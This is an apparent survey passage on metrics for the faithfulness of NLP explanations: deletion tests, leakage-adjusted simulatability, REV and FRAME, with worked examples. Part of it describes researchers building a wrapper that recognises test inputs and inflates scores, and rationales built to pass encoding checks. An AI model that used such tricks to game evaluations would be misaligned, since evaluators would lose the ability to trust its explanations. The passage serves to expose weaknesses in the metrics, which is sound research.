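A model that predicts as well as people and explains as they do may still reason differently. Researchers often train models on human explanations, and a model can learn to write these without changing how it predicts. The agreement would be better evidence of human-like reasoning if models came up with such explanations on their own. Narang and colleagues trained WT5 with fewer and fewer of e-SNLI's explanations while keeping all the labels. The BLEU score fell gradually, but accuracy stayed about the same. With only 100 explanations, the model still had a higher BLEU score than any of Camburu's networks, which had learned from more than half a million. BLEU seems to have measured how well the model had learned to write explanations. Narang and colleagues warn that their model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

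Extractive rationales raise the same problem. On the film reviews in ERASER, attention weights agreed with human markings better than LIME scores did (0.417 against 0.280). But when DeYoung and colleagues deleted each method's highest-scoring words, LIME's choices affected the model's confidence more, so attention was apparently worse at finding the words the model used. Human rationales themselves often do poorly on deletion tests.

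Lee and colleagues found a similar conflict in newer models. Besides using the two judges, they edited the visual evidence that a rationale cited and measured how much the model's decision changed. Training on rationales written from several perspectives improved both judges' ratings but made the model's decisions less sensitive to the cited evidence. A reader would have found the new rationales more accurate and consistent, even though the evidence in them had less influence on the decisions.

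## Do deletion tests show which words a model used?

Deletion tests check a rationale against the model's behavior instead of human judgment. A researcher removes the rationale from the text, or removes everything else, and measures how the model's confidence changes. The results are good evidence of how the model handles cut-down texts, but weaker evidence of which words it used in the original. A designer can also raise the scores enormously without changing any rationales.

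### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues included two deletion scores in the ERASER benchmark:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the rationale, x∖r is the text without the rationale, and m is the model's confidence in the label it predicted from the full text. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive with confidence 0.90. Its confidence falls to 0.40 without the rationale and to 0.85 with the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x∖r) = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is m(x) − m(r) = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Either score can be negative, for example when the model becomes more confident after the rationale is removed.

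Both scores depend on length. A "rationale" that consists of the entire text has a perfect sufficiency of zero, and removing it leaves the model with nothing. To compare methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues therefore selected the same number of words for each method. In another version, they deleted the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. If confidence falls by 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55, the average is 0.22. (The published formula has six terms, apparently because it also counts a step with nothing deleted, which would make the result 0.18.)

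Comprehensiveness tests whether the model needs the rationale, and sufficiency tests whether the rationale is enough. The two can rank words differently. Suppose a model classifies "Superb acting, and the script is not bad" as positive with confidence 0.90. Its confidence is 0.92 with "superb" alone and 0.75 without that word. It is 0.50 with "not" alone and 0.45 without it, because the sentence then calls the script bad. "Superb" has the better sufficiency (−0.02 against 0.40, where lower is better), but "not" has the better comprehensiveness (0.45 against 0.15).

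Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals are possible between any two of three common measures, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in confidence that the importance scores predict and the actual change. If a method doubles all its importance scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency stay the same because the order of the words does, but infidelity generally changes.

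Disagreement between tests of sufficiency and necessity can be informative. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) examines models that explain in English their decisions about text in other languages. If the cited evidence becomes more sufficient but less necessary, the paper treats it as closer to a summary, because the model could have predicted the same label from other parts of the text.

### The ranking on film reviews

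The ERASER results for film reviews show how much a ranking can depend on the metric. All four rows below use the same classifier, so the predictions are identical and only the importance scores differ. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's numerical representation.

| Importance scores | Agreement with human markings | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
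| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matches human judgments most closely, while LIME is best on both deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Gradients do better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency, although these gaps are small and the test set has only 200 reviews. On five of ERASER's seven datasets, attention matches human judgments most closely but another method has higher comprehensiveness. On the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME is best on all three measures.

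LIME may have an advantage on this test because it works in much the same way. It removes words and derives their importance scores from how the output changes. Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) make this point about Shapley value sampling in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*. That method adds words in random order and records how much each one changes the output. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.728 on film reviews, compared with 0.528 for the next best method. They found this unsurprising because the method is so close to the way the scores are calculated.

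Researchers can also skip the explanation method and search directly for the words with the best deletion scores. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) gave several methods the same computing budget on six datasets. Established methods such as LIME did not consistently beat a search that tried random selections of words and kept the best one, and only a more elaborate search that the researchers designed did. If a rationale is chosen to maximize its deletion score, that score can't be an independent check on the rationale.

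### One name, several formulas

Papers often use the names "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency" for different calculations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) subtracts the drop in confidence from 1 and counts negative drops as zero. The table applies each definition to the review from the first example, with confidences of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85.

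| Definition | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Better sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeYoung and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.05 | Lower |
| Hsia and colleagues | 0.50 | −0.05 | Higher |
| Carton and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.95 | Higher |

A sufficiency of 0.05 is therefore excellent under the first definition and terrible under the third.

Brinner and Zarrieß made three changes to both scores in their 2023 paper on input masks. They averaged each score over 19 cutoffs, from 5% to 95% of the words. They replaced words with padding tokens, a filler that the model had learned to ignore, rather than deleting the words. They measured confidence in the correct label rather than the predicted one.

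The last change matters when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a positive review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and deleting the rationale lowers that to 0.40. Comprehensiveness for the predicted label is 0.50. The new definition uses the correct label, whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is −0.50. The rationale gets a very bad score even though it correctly identifies the words that misled the model.

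More recent papers are also inconsistent. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) also uses the correct label, and it describes sufficiency as removing the rationale, although its formula keeps only the rationale. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses "sensitivity" as the main name for comprehensiveness. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), which adapts the scores to generated text, a faithful method should have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness, presumably because both scores there measure how much of the original output is preserved.

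Scores from different studies aren't comparable, even when their formulas look alike. LIME's comprehensiveness on film reviews is 0.187 in DeYoung's study, 0.38 in Hsia's and 0.496 in Brinner and Zarrieß's. The studies used different classifiers and cutoffs, so the higher scores aren't evidence that LIME improved.

### Why human rationales can score badly

Carton and colleagues applied deletion tests to rationales that people had marked, using six datasets and four kinds of model. The rationales often did not do well, as they should have if they were a gold standard for both kinds of evaluation. The same rationale can score worse when the classifier is more accurate. On five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forests.

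Sometimes a low score is the annotator's fault. In one item, the question is whether the album No Way Out came out in 1997. The annotator marked the evidence but left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is best. In another, a comment contains two personal attacks and the annotator marked only one. Sufficiency was 1.0, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the unmarked attack was enough for the model to keep its prediction.

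In other cases, a good rationale scores low because of the model. An e-SNLI annotator correctly marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences. Comprehensiveness was 0.999, so the model's prediction depended on those words, but sufficiency was 0.002. The model had apparently not learned to recognize the contradiction from the two words alone.

A model's default guess can also distort the scores. The personal-attack dataset has many harmless comments in which annotators marked nothing, so their rationales are empty. The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. For one harmless comment, the empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of zero.

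To correct for this, Carton and colleagues compare each score with the model's confidence on an empty input. Suppose the classifier in the first example is 30% confident when it sees no text. Its confidence can then fall by at most 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Deleting the rationale lowered its confidence by 0.50, so normalized comprehensiveness is 0.50/0.60, or 0.83. The rationale alone preserved 0.55 of the 0.60, so normalized sufficiency is 0.92. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments turned out to be barely more informative than an empty text. The correction also removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between supported and refuted claims in FEVER.

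Two problems remain after normalization. The scores kept fluctuating during training after accuracy had stabilized, so the same rationale can score differently on two equally accurate versions of a model. A fall in confidence also doesn't always mean worse answers. On MultiRC, sufficiency was 0.85, yet RoBERTa answered more questions correctly from the human rationales than from the full text.

### Texts unlike anything in training

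The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on. If the model's confidence falls, the cause may be that useful words are gone or that the remaining text is unfamiliar.

Hase and colleagues think this version of the objection is too weak. For a given trained model, the cause is clear, since the researcher changed the words and the confidence fell. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but the model's behavior on inputs far from that data depends heavily on its random starting weights and other chance factors in training.

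A classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words illustrates a problem with deletion tests. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder symbol. Every altered input is then the same lone placeholder, which the classifier never saw in training. The classifier's confidence on that input is largely accidental, yet every importance score depends on it. The effect should usually be less extreme in real texts, which are longer, but it is still present.

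One reply is to retrain the model on texts with gaps, so that such texts are familiar to it. In a method called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers delete the supposedly important words from the training and test data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy falls. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) list several problems with this method in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Retraining takes a lot of computation, leaks the correct label (presumably because the pattern of missing words can reveal it), and tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. The new model may also learn to use other words that carry the same information, which would make a faithful rationale look unimportant. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR evaluates explanations only in aggregate, so it can't determine whether a particular rationale is faithful.

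The other reply is to include texts with words removed in the original training. Hase and colleagues gave the model a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random. This made the model much more robust to missing words and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, which is a modest loss if the explanations matter.

Madsen and colleagues developed the idea further. During training, they mask anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each batch and leave the other half intact. Before scoring an explanation, they check whether the masked texts are unlike those the model was trained on, using a statistical test that compares its internal activations with those for validation texts masked at random. They then mask the most important words step by step, recalculating importance each time because a duplicate word may matter only after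 the other copy is masked. An explanation counts as faithful only if the model does worse than it would with random words masked.

Across 16 datasets, methods that work by masking words were consistently more faithful on models trained this way. The familiarity test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar. The method also requires control over training, so an outsider can't use it on a model a company has already released.

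*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of faithfulness. Importance scores must predict the effects of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Ordinary deletion tests fail the second condition. Hsia and colleagues are skeptical even of tests that meet it, arguing that removing a known flaw from a test gives no positive reason to think that its score measures faithfulness.

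### Better scores for the same rationales

Hsia and colleagues showed how freely a designer can choose a model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs. They put a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. A second network, the case detector, first classifies the input as a normal text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale removed. The wrapper sends normal texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and rationales stay the same. It reports 100% confidence in the label for a rationale on its own and zero for a text without its rationale.

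These results are for film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the rationale. The classifier's F1 is 92.4% throughout. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both scores. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a neutral input and the real one.

| Rationales from | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | −0.11 → −0.09 |
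| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | −0.08 → −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | −0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.06 → 0.12 |

Sufficiency barely changed for the three real methods because it was already near its limit. If the model predicts a label with confidence c from the full text, comprehensiveness can't exceed c and this version of sufficiency can't exceed 1 − c, so the two can't add up to more than 1. On film reviews, the average sum of the two scores rose from 0.14 to 0.78.

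These results undermine rankings based on the scores. Adding the wrapper moved attention from well below LIME on comprehensiveness to above it, although neither method's rationales had changed. Random words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while the best method without it scored 0.38.

Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, so it isn't a concern for a researcher comparing several methods on one ordinary classifier. The risk is greater on a leaderboard where each team submits its own model, or when the scores are part of the training objective, as in UNIREX. Some of UNIREX's improvement on these scores could come from the model learning how to respond to shortened texts, with no change in how it processes full ones.

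Brinner and Zarrieß (2024), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, try to avoid this. They train a model to choose rationales that are enough to predict the label and that leave little evidence for it in the remaining text. They use the cut-down texts only to improve how the model chooses words, not to train it to classify those texts. This should limit the problem, although the same network chooses the words and predicts the label, and the deletion scores still measure something close to what it was trained for.

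Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which addresses a different kind of cheating. In a system that selects words (the rationale) and then predicts from them, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of words, for instance by choosing a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X is a separate model trained on randomly masked texts with their correct labels. It is given only the rationale, and if its accuracy is far below the system's own, the rationale probably encodes the answer in this way. Hsia and colleagues set the limit at a 10% drop.

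They passed the test with rationales that used nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. For each review, they selected the words that occur most disproportionately in training reviews with that label. With one word per review, EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate, far below the classifier's 92.5%, so the rationales failed. With ten words, its accuracy was 83.7%, just inside the limit, and with 100 words it was 92.4%.

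Words typical of negative reviews may well be decent evidence that a review is negative, so these rationales are less absurd than a code of periods and commas. But they would be the same for any classifier that predicted the same labels, whatever words it relied on, and EVAL-X can't distinguish them from faithful ones. In a second trick, the researchers used access to EVAL-X to find a single word in the review that made it predict the desired label. Without access, they trained four imitations of it and let them vote, which worked with rationales of 50 words or more.

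### Repairs for larger models

Researchers still use the original scores. Two years after Hsia's study, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) said they were recognized in the literature as "reliable and effective". *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to test whether explanations remain faithful after parts of a large language model are removed to save computation.

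*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses an editing model to replace important words with others that fit the sentence. On a classifier fine-tuned for sentiment, editing, erasing and masking all ranked explanation methods in much the same order. On a general instruction-following model without this fine-tuning, erasing and masking gave different rankings from editing, probably because they produce unnatural texts. *F-Fidelity* (2024) tests a new metric on explanations damaged by increasing amounts of random noise, so the correct ranking is known in advance. The new metric recovered that ranking better than existing metrics did. This is a useful check, but telling a good explanation from a damaged copy may be easier than comparing two methods with different faults.

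Another approach is to remove words at random, with probabilities based on their importance scores. In the "soft" version of sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this rewards methods that give every word a high score. On one set of film reviews, random importance scores kept an average of 80 words and got a sufficiency score of 0.132. Most of the real methods kept about 20 words or fewer and got less than 0.09.

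Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The words keep the same ranking, but the expected share falls from 50% to about 36%. Huang and Chan then average the results over many target shares.

With this correction, random scores came last on soft sufficiency for both language models tested. But on soft comprehensiveness, they beat three of the eight real methods on one model, and beat two and tied with a third on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the target share was above half. Huang and Chan couldn't tell whether this was because the models need a lot of context or because the methods ranked the top words badly. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that it still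 gives the model inputs that don't resemble natural text.

Large language models can answer from knowledge stored in training, a problem that better deletion can't solve. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this is partly why deletion tests are unreliable for these models. If a model learned a fact in training, it may give the same answer after a researcher deletes the sentence that states it. The result could mean that the rationale was unfaithful, or that the model originally used the sentence and relied on stored knowledge once it was deleted. The sentence-level study found a related effect in generated biographies, where models could often produce plausible text without the deleted sentences. Altering a prompt can also cause unrelated behavior, such as a refusal to answer.

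Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what an explanation is supposed to establish in a particular setting and choose the test to match, rather than look for one correct score. They argue that a rationale has no fixed meaning, because "these words matter" could mean that the model needed the words or that the words were enough on their own. Their example is a US lender, which must give rejected applicants all the principal reasons for the decision. A test closer to comprehensiveness seems to suit this rule, since a list of reasons could be sufficient for the rejection and still omit an important one.

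Lending also has a natural alternative to deletion. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed that the lender replace an applicant's values, such as credit history, with those of an approved reference profile and measure how the score changes. Shanklin and colleagues found that the lending setting justifies only some of the choices in this procedure. Still, a missing credit history has an obvious replacement, unlike a missing word in a film review.

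## Does the explanation help someone predict the model?

Researchers can evaluate a free-text rationale by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's output, a property called simulatability. Deletion tests can't score these rationales because their sentences are not part of the input. Rationales often help observers predict the output, but much of the gain can come from revealing the answer, and even a large gain doesn't show that a rationale is faithful.

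The observer can be a person or another model. It guesses the model's output once from the input alone and once from the input plus the rationale, and the score is the difference in accuracy:

gain = accuracy(output | input, rationale) − accuracy(output | input)

If an observer correctly guesses 70 of a model's 100 answers from the questions alone and 82 with the rationales, the rationales improve prediction accuracy by 12 percentage points. A guess counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, so when the model is wrong, a good rationale should lead the observer to the same wrong answer.

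### Rationales that give the answer away

One CoS-E question asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The options are Mexico and four places such as a diner and a kitchen. The human rationale is "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country." An observer could pick the answer from this sentence without reading the question, a problem called label leakage. Leakage inflates the measured gain in prediction accuracy, since "It is Mexico" would score just as well as a real reason. Explanations in e-SNLI can leak a label without naming it, because sentences of the form "A is not a B" usually accompany the contradiction label.

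Hase and colleagues used a T5 model as the observer and estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak. They don't consider leakage a fault, since a good reason usually points to the answer. The estimates are probably somewhat high, because the observer had to choose one of three options and a lucky guess counted as a leak.

Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, showed people the rationale and the answer options but not the question, and let them reply "cannot tell". With a later version of CoS-E that has five options per question, people picked the correct answer in 43% of 100 cases. With ECQA, a more carefully written set of explanations for the same questions, they did so in 78%.

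The researchers also sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by whether they leak the answer and whether they add background knowledge. They then trained a T5 model to answer from the question and the human rationale. Without rationales, a T5 model was 57.0% accurate.

| Type of rationale | Share of rationales | Accuracy with them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks, adds knowledge | 6.7% | 97.6% |
| Leaks, adds no knowledge | 44.8% | 96.3% |
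| Doesn't leak, adds knowledge | 4.8% | 71.2% |
| Doesn't leak, adds no knowledge | 43.7% | 58.0% |

When a rationale leaks, background knowledge makes almost no difference to the model. Knowledge seems to help when the rationale doesn't leak, but that result comes from only 59 items.

### Adjusting for leakage

Hase and colleagues designed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to stop leaking rationales from dominating the score. They trained the observer on the model's outputs and randomly hid the input or the rationale during training, so that it learned to guess from either one alone. The calculation has four steps:

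1. For each item, the observer guesses the output from the input alone, from the rationale alone, and from both.
2. An item's effect is 1 if the observer is right only with the rationale added to the input, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise.
3. A rationale counts as leaking if the observer guesses correctly from the rationale alone. The average effect is LAS₁ for leaking rationales and LAS₀ for the others.
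4. The final score is LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak. They correct the observer on 30 items and mislead it on 2, so LAS₁ is 28/80 = 0.35. The other 20 rationales correct it on 1 item and mislead it on 3, so LAS₀ is −2/20 = −0.10. The plain average over all 100 items is (28 − 2)/100 = 0.26. The adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.10)/2 = 0.125, less than half as much, because it gives the 20 rationales that don't leak the same total weight as the 80 that do.

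When nearly all items leak, equal weighting makes the score depend heavily on the few that don't. In the example, each non-leaking item has four times the weight of a leaking one. With 97% leakage, it would have about 32 times the weight.

The adjustment also doesn't remove the benefit of leakage. An observer that can predict the output from the rationale alone will nearly always predict it when given the input too. LAS₁ therefore mostly reflects how often the observer was wrong before it saw the rationale, and a rationale that only restates the answer can still get a high LAS₁.

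### Results on CoS-E and e-SNLI

The table shows the adjusted scores in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, for the four T5 designs described earlier. In the human row, the observer predicts the human answer from the human explanation.

| Explanations | e-SNLI: LAS | e-SNLI: BLEU | CoS-E: LAS | CoS-E: BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | does not apply | 14.73 ± 3.84 | does not apply |
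| Joint, based on the input | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 19.54 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 6.33 |
| Joint, based on input and answer | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 19.41 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 5.43 |
| Serial, one per question | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 19.96 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 7.12 |
| Serial, one per possible answer | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 20.94 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 7.14 |

The designs that write an explanation for a particular answer did better than their counterparts that see only the input. The joint input-only design did worst because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. The serial design that writes one explanation per question tended to leak the output on items where the observer could already guess it.

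Hase and colleagues concluded that the best design roughly matches human explanations, at least in its effect on this observer. That comparison is weaker with RoBERTa as the observer instead of T5. Human e-SNLI explanations then scored −1.09 and the best design scored 4.74 ± 9.68, an interval too wide to be of much use.

They also reported that BLEU doesn't correlate with the adjusted score. The two joint designs support this, since their BLEU scores on e-SNLI are almost identical while their adjusted scores differ by 20 points. But the design with the highest BLEU also has the highest adjusted score of the four on both datasets, so the table is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated.

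The researchers also penalized leakage when they trained the joint models to help the observer. For the answer-based design on CoS-E, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. With the more stable of two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was significant, a rise from −15.83 to −10.08 for the input-only design on e-SNLI. That rise may not be a real improvement, because the ordinary version of this model scored −5.55 and −4.66 when the researchers retrained it with different random seeds.

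### Two checks against people

In the first check, three of the paper's authors took the observer's place for 600 items. None of them saw the same item in more than one form, so one might see only the input, another only the explanation, and the third both. In 78% of cases, they agreed with T5 on whether an explanation leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53).

T5 and the human observer agreed much less on whether an explanation helped, with a correlation of 0.29. Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the person. Most of the others made no difference, often because the person could guess the output from the input alone. Of the 85 that misled T5, 23 misled the person. T5 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a person when measuring leakage, but a poor one for judging whether a particular explanation helps.

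In the second check, crowd workers rated how well explanations showed why someone had picked an answer, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had no clear relationship with an explanation's effect on the observer. Leaking CoS-E explanations that helped the observer averaged 2.58, and those that misled it averaged 2.39, with overlapping confidence intervals. The best predictor of a rating was whether the observer could guess the output from the explanation alone. This is also a problem for human ratings, because workers had been instructed to give low ratings to explanations that merely repeat the answer.

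### Predicting the correct answer instead

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, changed the observer's target from the model's output to the correct answer. They had a practical reason, since they were adding noise to a model's input until its outputs became gibberish that no observer could predict. They call the result rationale quality:

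quality = accuracy(correct answer | input, rationale) − accuracy(correct answer | input)

Scoring the observer against the correct answers instead of the model's outputs brings prediction accuracy back into the explanation score. Suppose an observer answers 70% of questions correctly without rationales, and always adopts the answer a rationale supports when given one. Model A is right 60% of the time and model B 90%, and both write rationales that perfectly reveal their answers. The change in the observer's accuracy gives A a score of −10 points and B a score of +20. If the observer were predicting the models' outputs, it would be right every time for both.

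On CoS-E, human rationales scored 21.26 on this measure. A joint model that answers and explains scored −6.21, and a model that writes a rationale before choosing an answer scored −12.11. On e-SNLI, the scores were 7.77, −0.86 and −1.63, in the same order. The negative scores mean that the generated rationales led the observer away from the correct answer more often than towards it. The scores don't show whether the joint model's rationales matched its own answers.

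Sun and colleagues used the same formula but called it simulatability. Their generated CoS-E rationales scored −13.1, because a second model's accuracy was 43.9% with them and 57.0% without them. For ECQA, the score was −12.4. Poor rationales can therefore make a second model less accurate. The scores don't measure whether rationales help people predict a model, because the generator wrote each rationale from the question and options without giving an answer of its own, so there was no model output to predict.

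### What a rationale adds

Neither score separates a real reason from a sentence that merely combines the question with the answer. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, such a vacuous rationale would be that they can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure how much a rationale adds to such a sentence:

REV = log p(answer | rationale, vacuous sentence) − log p(answer | vacuous sentence)

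Two trained models supply the probabilities. If the answer's probability is 0.40 with the vacuous sentence alone and 0.80 with the rationale added, REV is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. REV is zero if the rationale leaves the probability unchanged, and −0.69 if the rationale lowers it to 0.20.

On ECQA, the adjusted score and Wiegreffe's measure both gave vacuous rationales high scores, while REV, by definition, gave them low ones. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human judges did on 230 questions. The other two measures reversed the last two sources.

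REV's values are hard to compare across datasets. Human explanations scored 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen and colleagues attribute the e-SNLI result to explanations that follow templates without giving a reason. The baseline may also be partly responsible. REV can't exceed −log p(answer | vacuous sentence), and in e-SNLI the vacuous sentence already states whether the premise implies or contradicts the hypothesis. If that sentence alone gives the label a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation scores only 0.05.

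By design, REV doesn't measure whether the model's answer is right. The researchers tested it on chains of thought that two older language models wrote for commonsense questions. GPT-3's chains of thought averaged 0.92 and LaMDA's 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. REV also doesn't measure whether the rationale is true, so a false statement can score well if it supports the model's answer.

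### Testing the metrics themselves

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, propose three tests for metrics of this kind. A metric should give its highest score to a reference rationale that fits the model's output perfectly. Its score should change when the meaning of that rationale changes, but not when only the wording does. Its score for the reference rationale should not depend on how accurate the model is.

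They use the predicted answer itself as the reference rationale. The table shows some results on CoS-E, in percentage points. "Pretrained" observers had already learned from large amounts of general text, and the last observer had not.

| Observer | Gain from the restated answer (higher is better) | Change in score when its meaning changes (higher is better) | Gap between the model's right and wrong answers (lower is better) |
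| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained, predicts the correct answer | 17.9 | 83.1 | 27.6 |
| Pretrained, predicts the model's output | 18.6 | 15.1 | 23.2 |
| Not pretrained, predicts the model's output | 23.8 | 26.2 | 5.4 |

The first row corresponds to Wiegreffe's measure, and the second is close to Hase's without the leakage adjustment. Chan and colleagues recommend the third because a pretrained observer's score mixes its own knowledge with the rationale's contribution. On e-SNLI, restating the answer raised accuracy by 54.8 points with the untrained observer but only 9.1 with the pretrained one that predicts the same outputs. The gains differ largely because the pretrained observer had less room to improve. An observer that already guesses 90% of outputs can gain at most 10 points, so a gain means little unless the paper also reports the observer's accuracy without rationales.

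The researchers also tried to test the untrained observer with people. They replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", to stop five annotators from using their knowledge of language. The restated answer raised the annotators' accuracy by 71.6 points on the encoded text, compared with 51.6 points on ordinary text.

The first test conflicts with what the other metrics are meant to measure. A rationale that only restates the answer is pure leakage, which Hase's score is meant to discount and REV is meant to score at zero. A metric that gives it the highest possible score measures only whether the rationale fits the output. Chan and colleagues accept this limit and conclude that researchers need to look beyond such metrics, because the best-scoring rationale reveals very little about how the model reached its answer.

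### Language models as observers

An observer's prior knowledge is a bigger problem when the observer is a general-purpose language model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models as observers of other systems, including programs that play the survival game Crafter and classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and criminal reoffending. None of the observed systems was an NLP model.

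In the game, the observer reads an explanation and writes five tests. Each test changes the game and predicts the action that the explanation implies will follow. If the explanation is that a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the observer might remove the iron and predict a different action. The researchers then run the program on the changed game. The score is the share of predictions that come true, so the observer's opinion of the explanation doesn't affect it. This also makes leakage less of a problem, because an explanation that names the original action doesn't reveal what the program will do in a different situation.

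Explanations written by language models scored between 0.14 and 0.18 when nothing checked their claims against the program, even though their fluency scores were 0.96 or higher. Kim's system, FAX, tests the claims in a draft and removes those that fail, which raised the score to 0.46. Asking the model to reflect on its draft without running such tests left the score at 0.18. FAX has some advantage here because it checks claims the same way the benchmark scores them, by changing the game and running the program.

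Guessing would score 0.50 on the three classifiers. A language model that wrote explanations without querying the classifiers scored 0.74, and FAX scored 0.70. The language model's training data presumably linked high glucose to diabetes, so it could describe what a typical classifier would do. The researchers then removed the most important feature from each classifier's data and retrained the classifiers. FAX scored 0.71 on the new classifiers, while the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text. High simulatability on a familiar task may therefore reflect general knowledge more than anything specific to the model being explained.

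Kim and colleagues did not check whether the explanations help people predict the systems. Their tests also vary with the explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy.

### Must a helpful explanation be faithful?

A helpful explanation doesn't have to be faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued with their example of random highlights. An unfaithful explanation can also score well on simulatability. If it restates the answer, an observer can predict the output perfectly without learning what caused it. The post-hoc version of NILE, whose explanations always match its label, would probably do well too. As Chan and colleagues point out, treating an observer's success as evidence of faithfulness assumes that the observer reasons much as the model does. The model can't serve as its own observer, because it would predict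 its output perfectly without any rationale.

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether answers and rationales are linked inside a T5 model that produces both. As they added more noise to the input, both outputs broke down at about the same noise level. When they masked the input words that mattered most for the answer and retrained the model, the quality of its rationales declined more than when they masked random words. Likewise, masking the words that mattered most for the rationale hurt the answers more than masking random words. These results suggest that the two outputs depend on some of the same information, which the researchers describe as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

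Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, tested the metrics on explanations that could not be faithful. They gave an explanation generator only the predicted label, without the image or sentence the label was about. Its explanations had an adjusted simulatability of 0.068, higher than the 0.047 for explanations generated from the full input. The difference is small, but a measure of faithfulness should have given the full-input explanations a clearly higher score.

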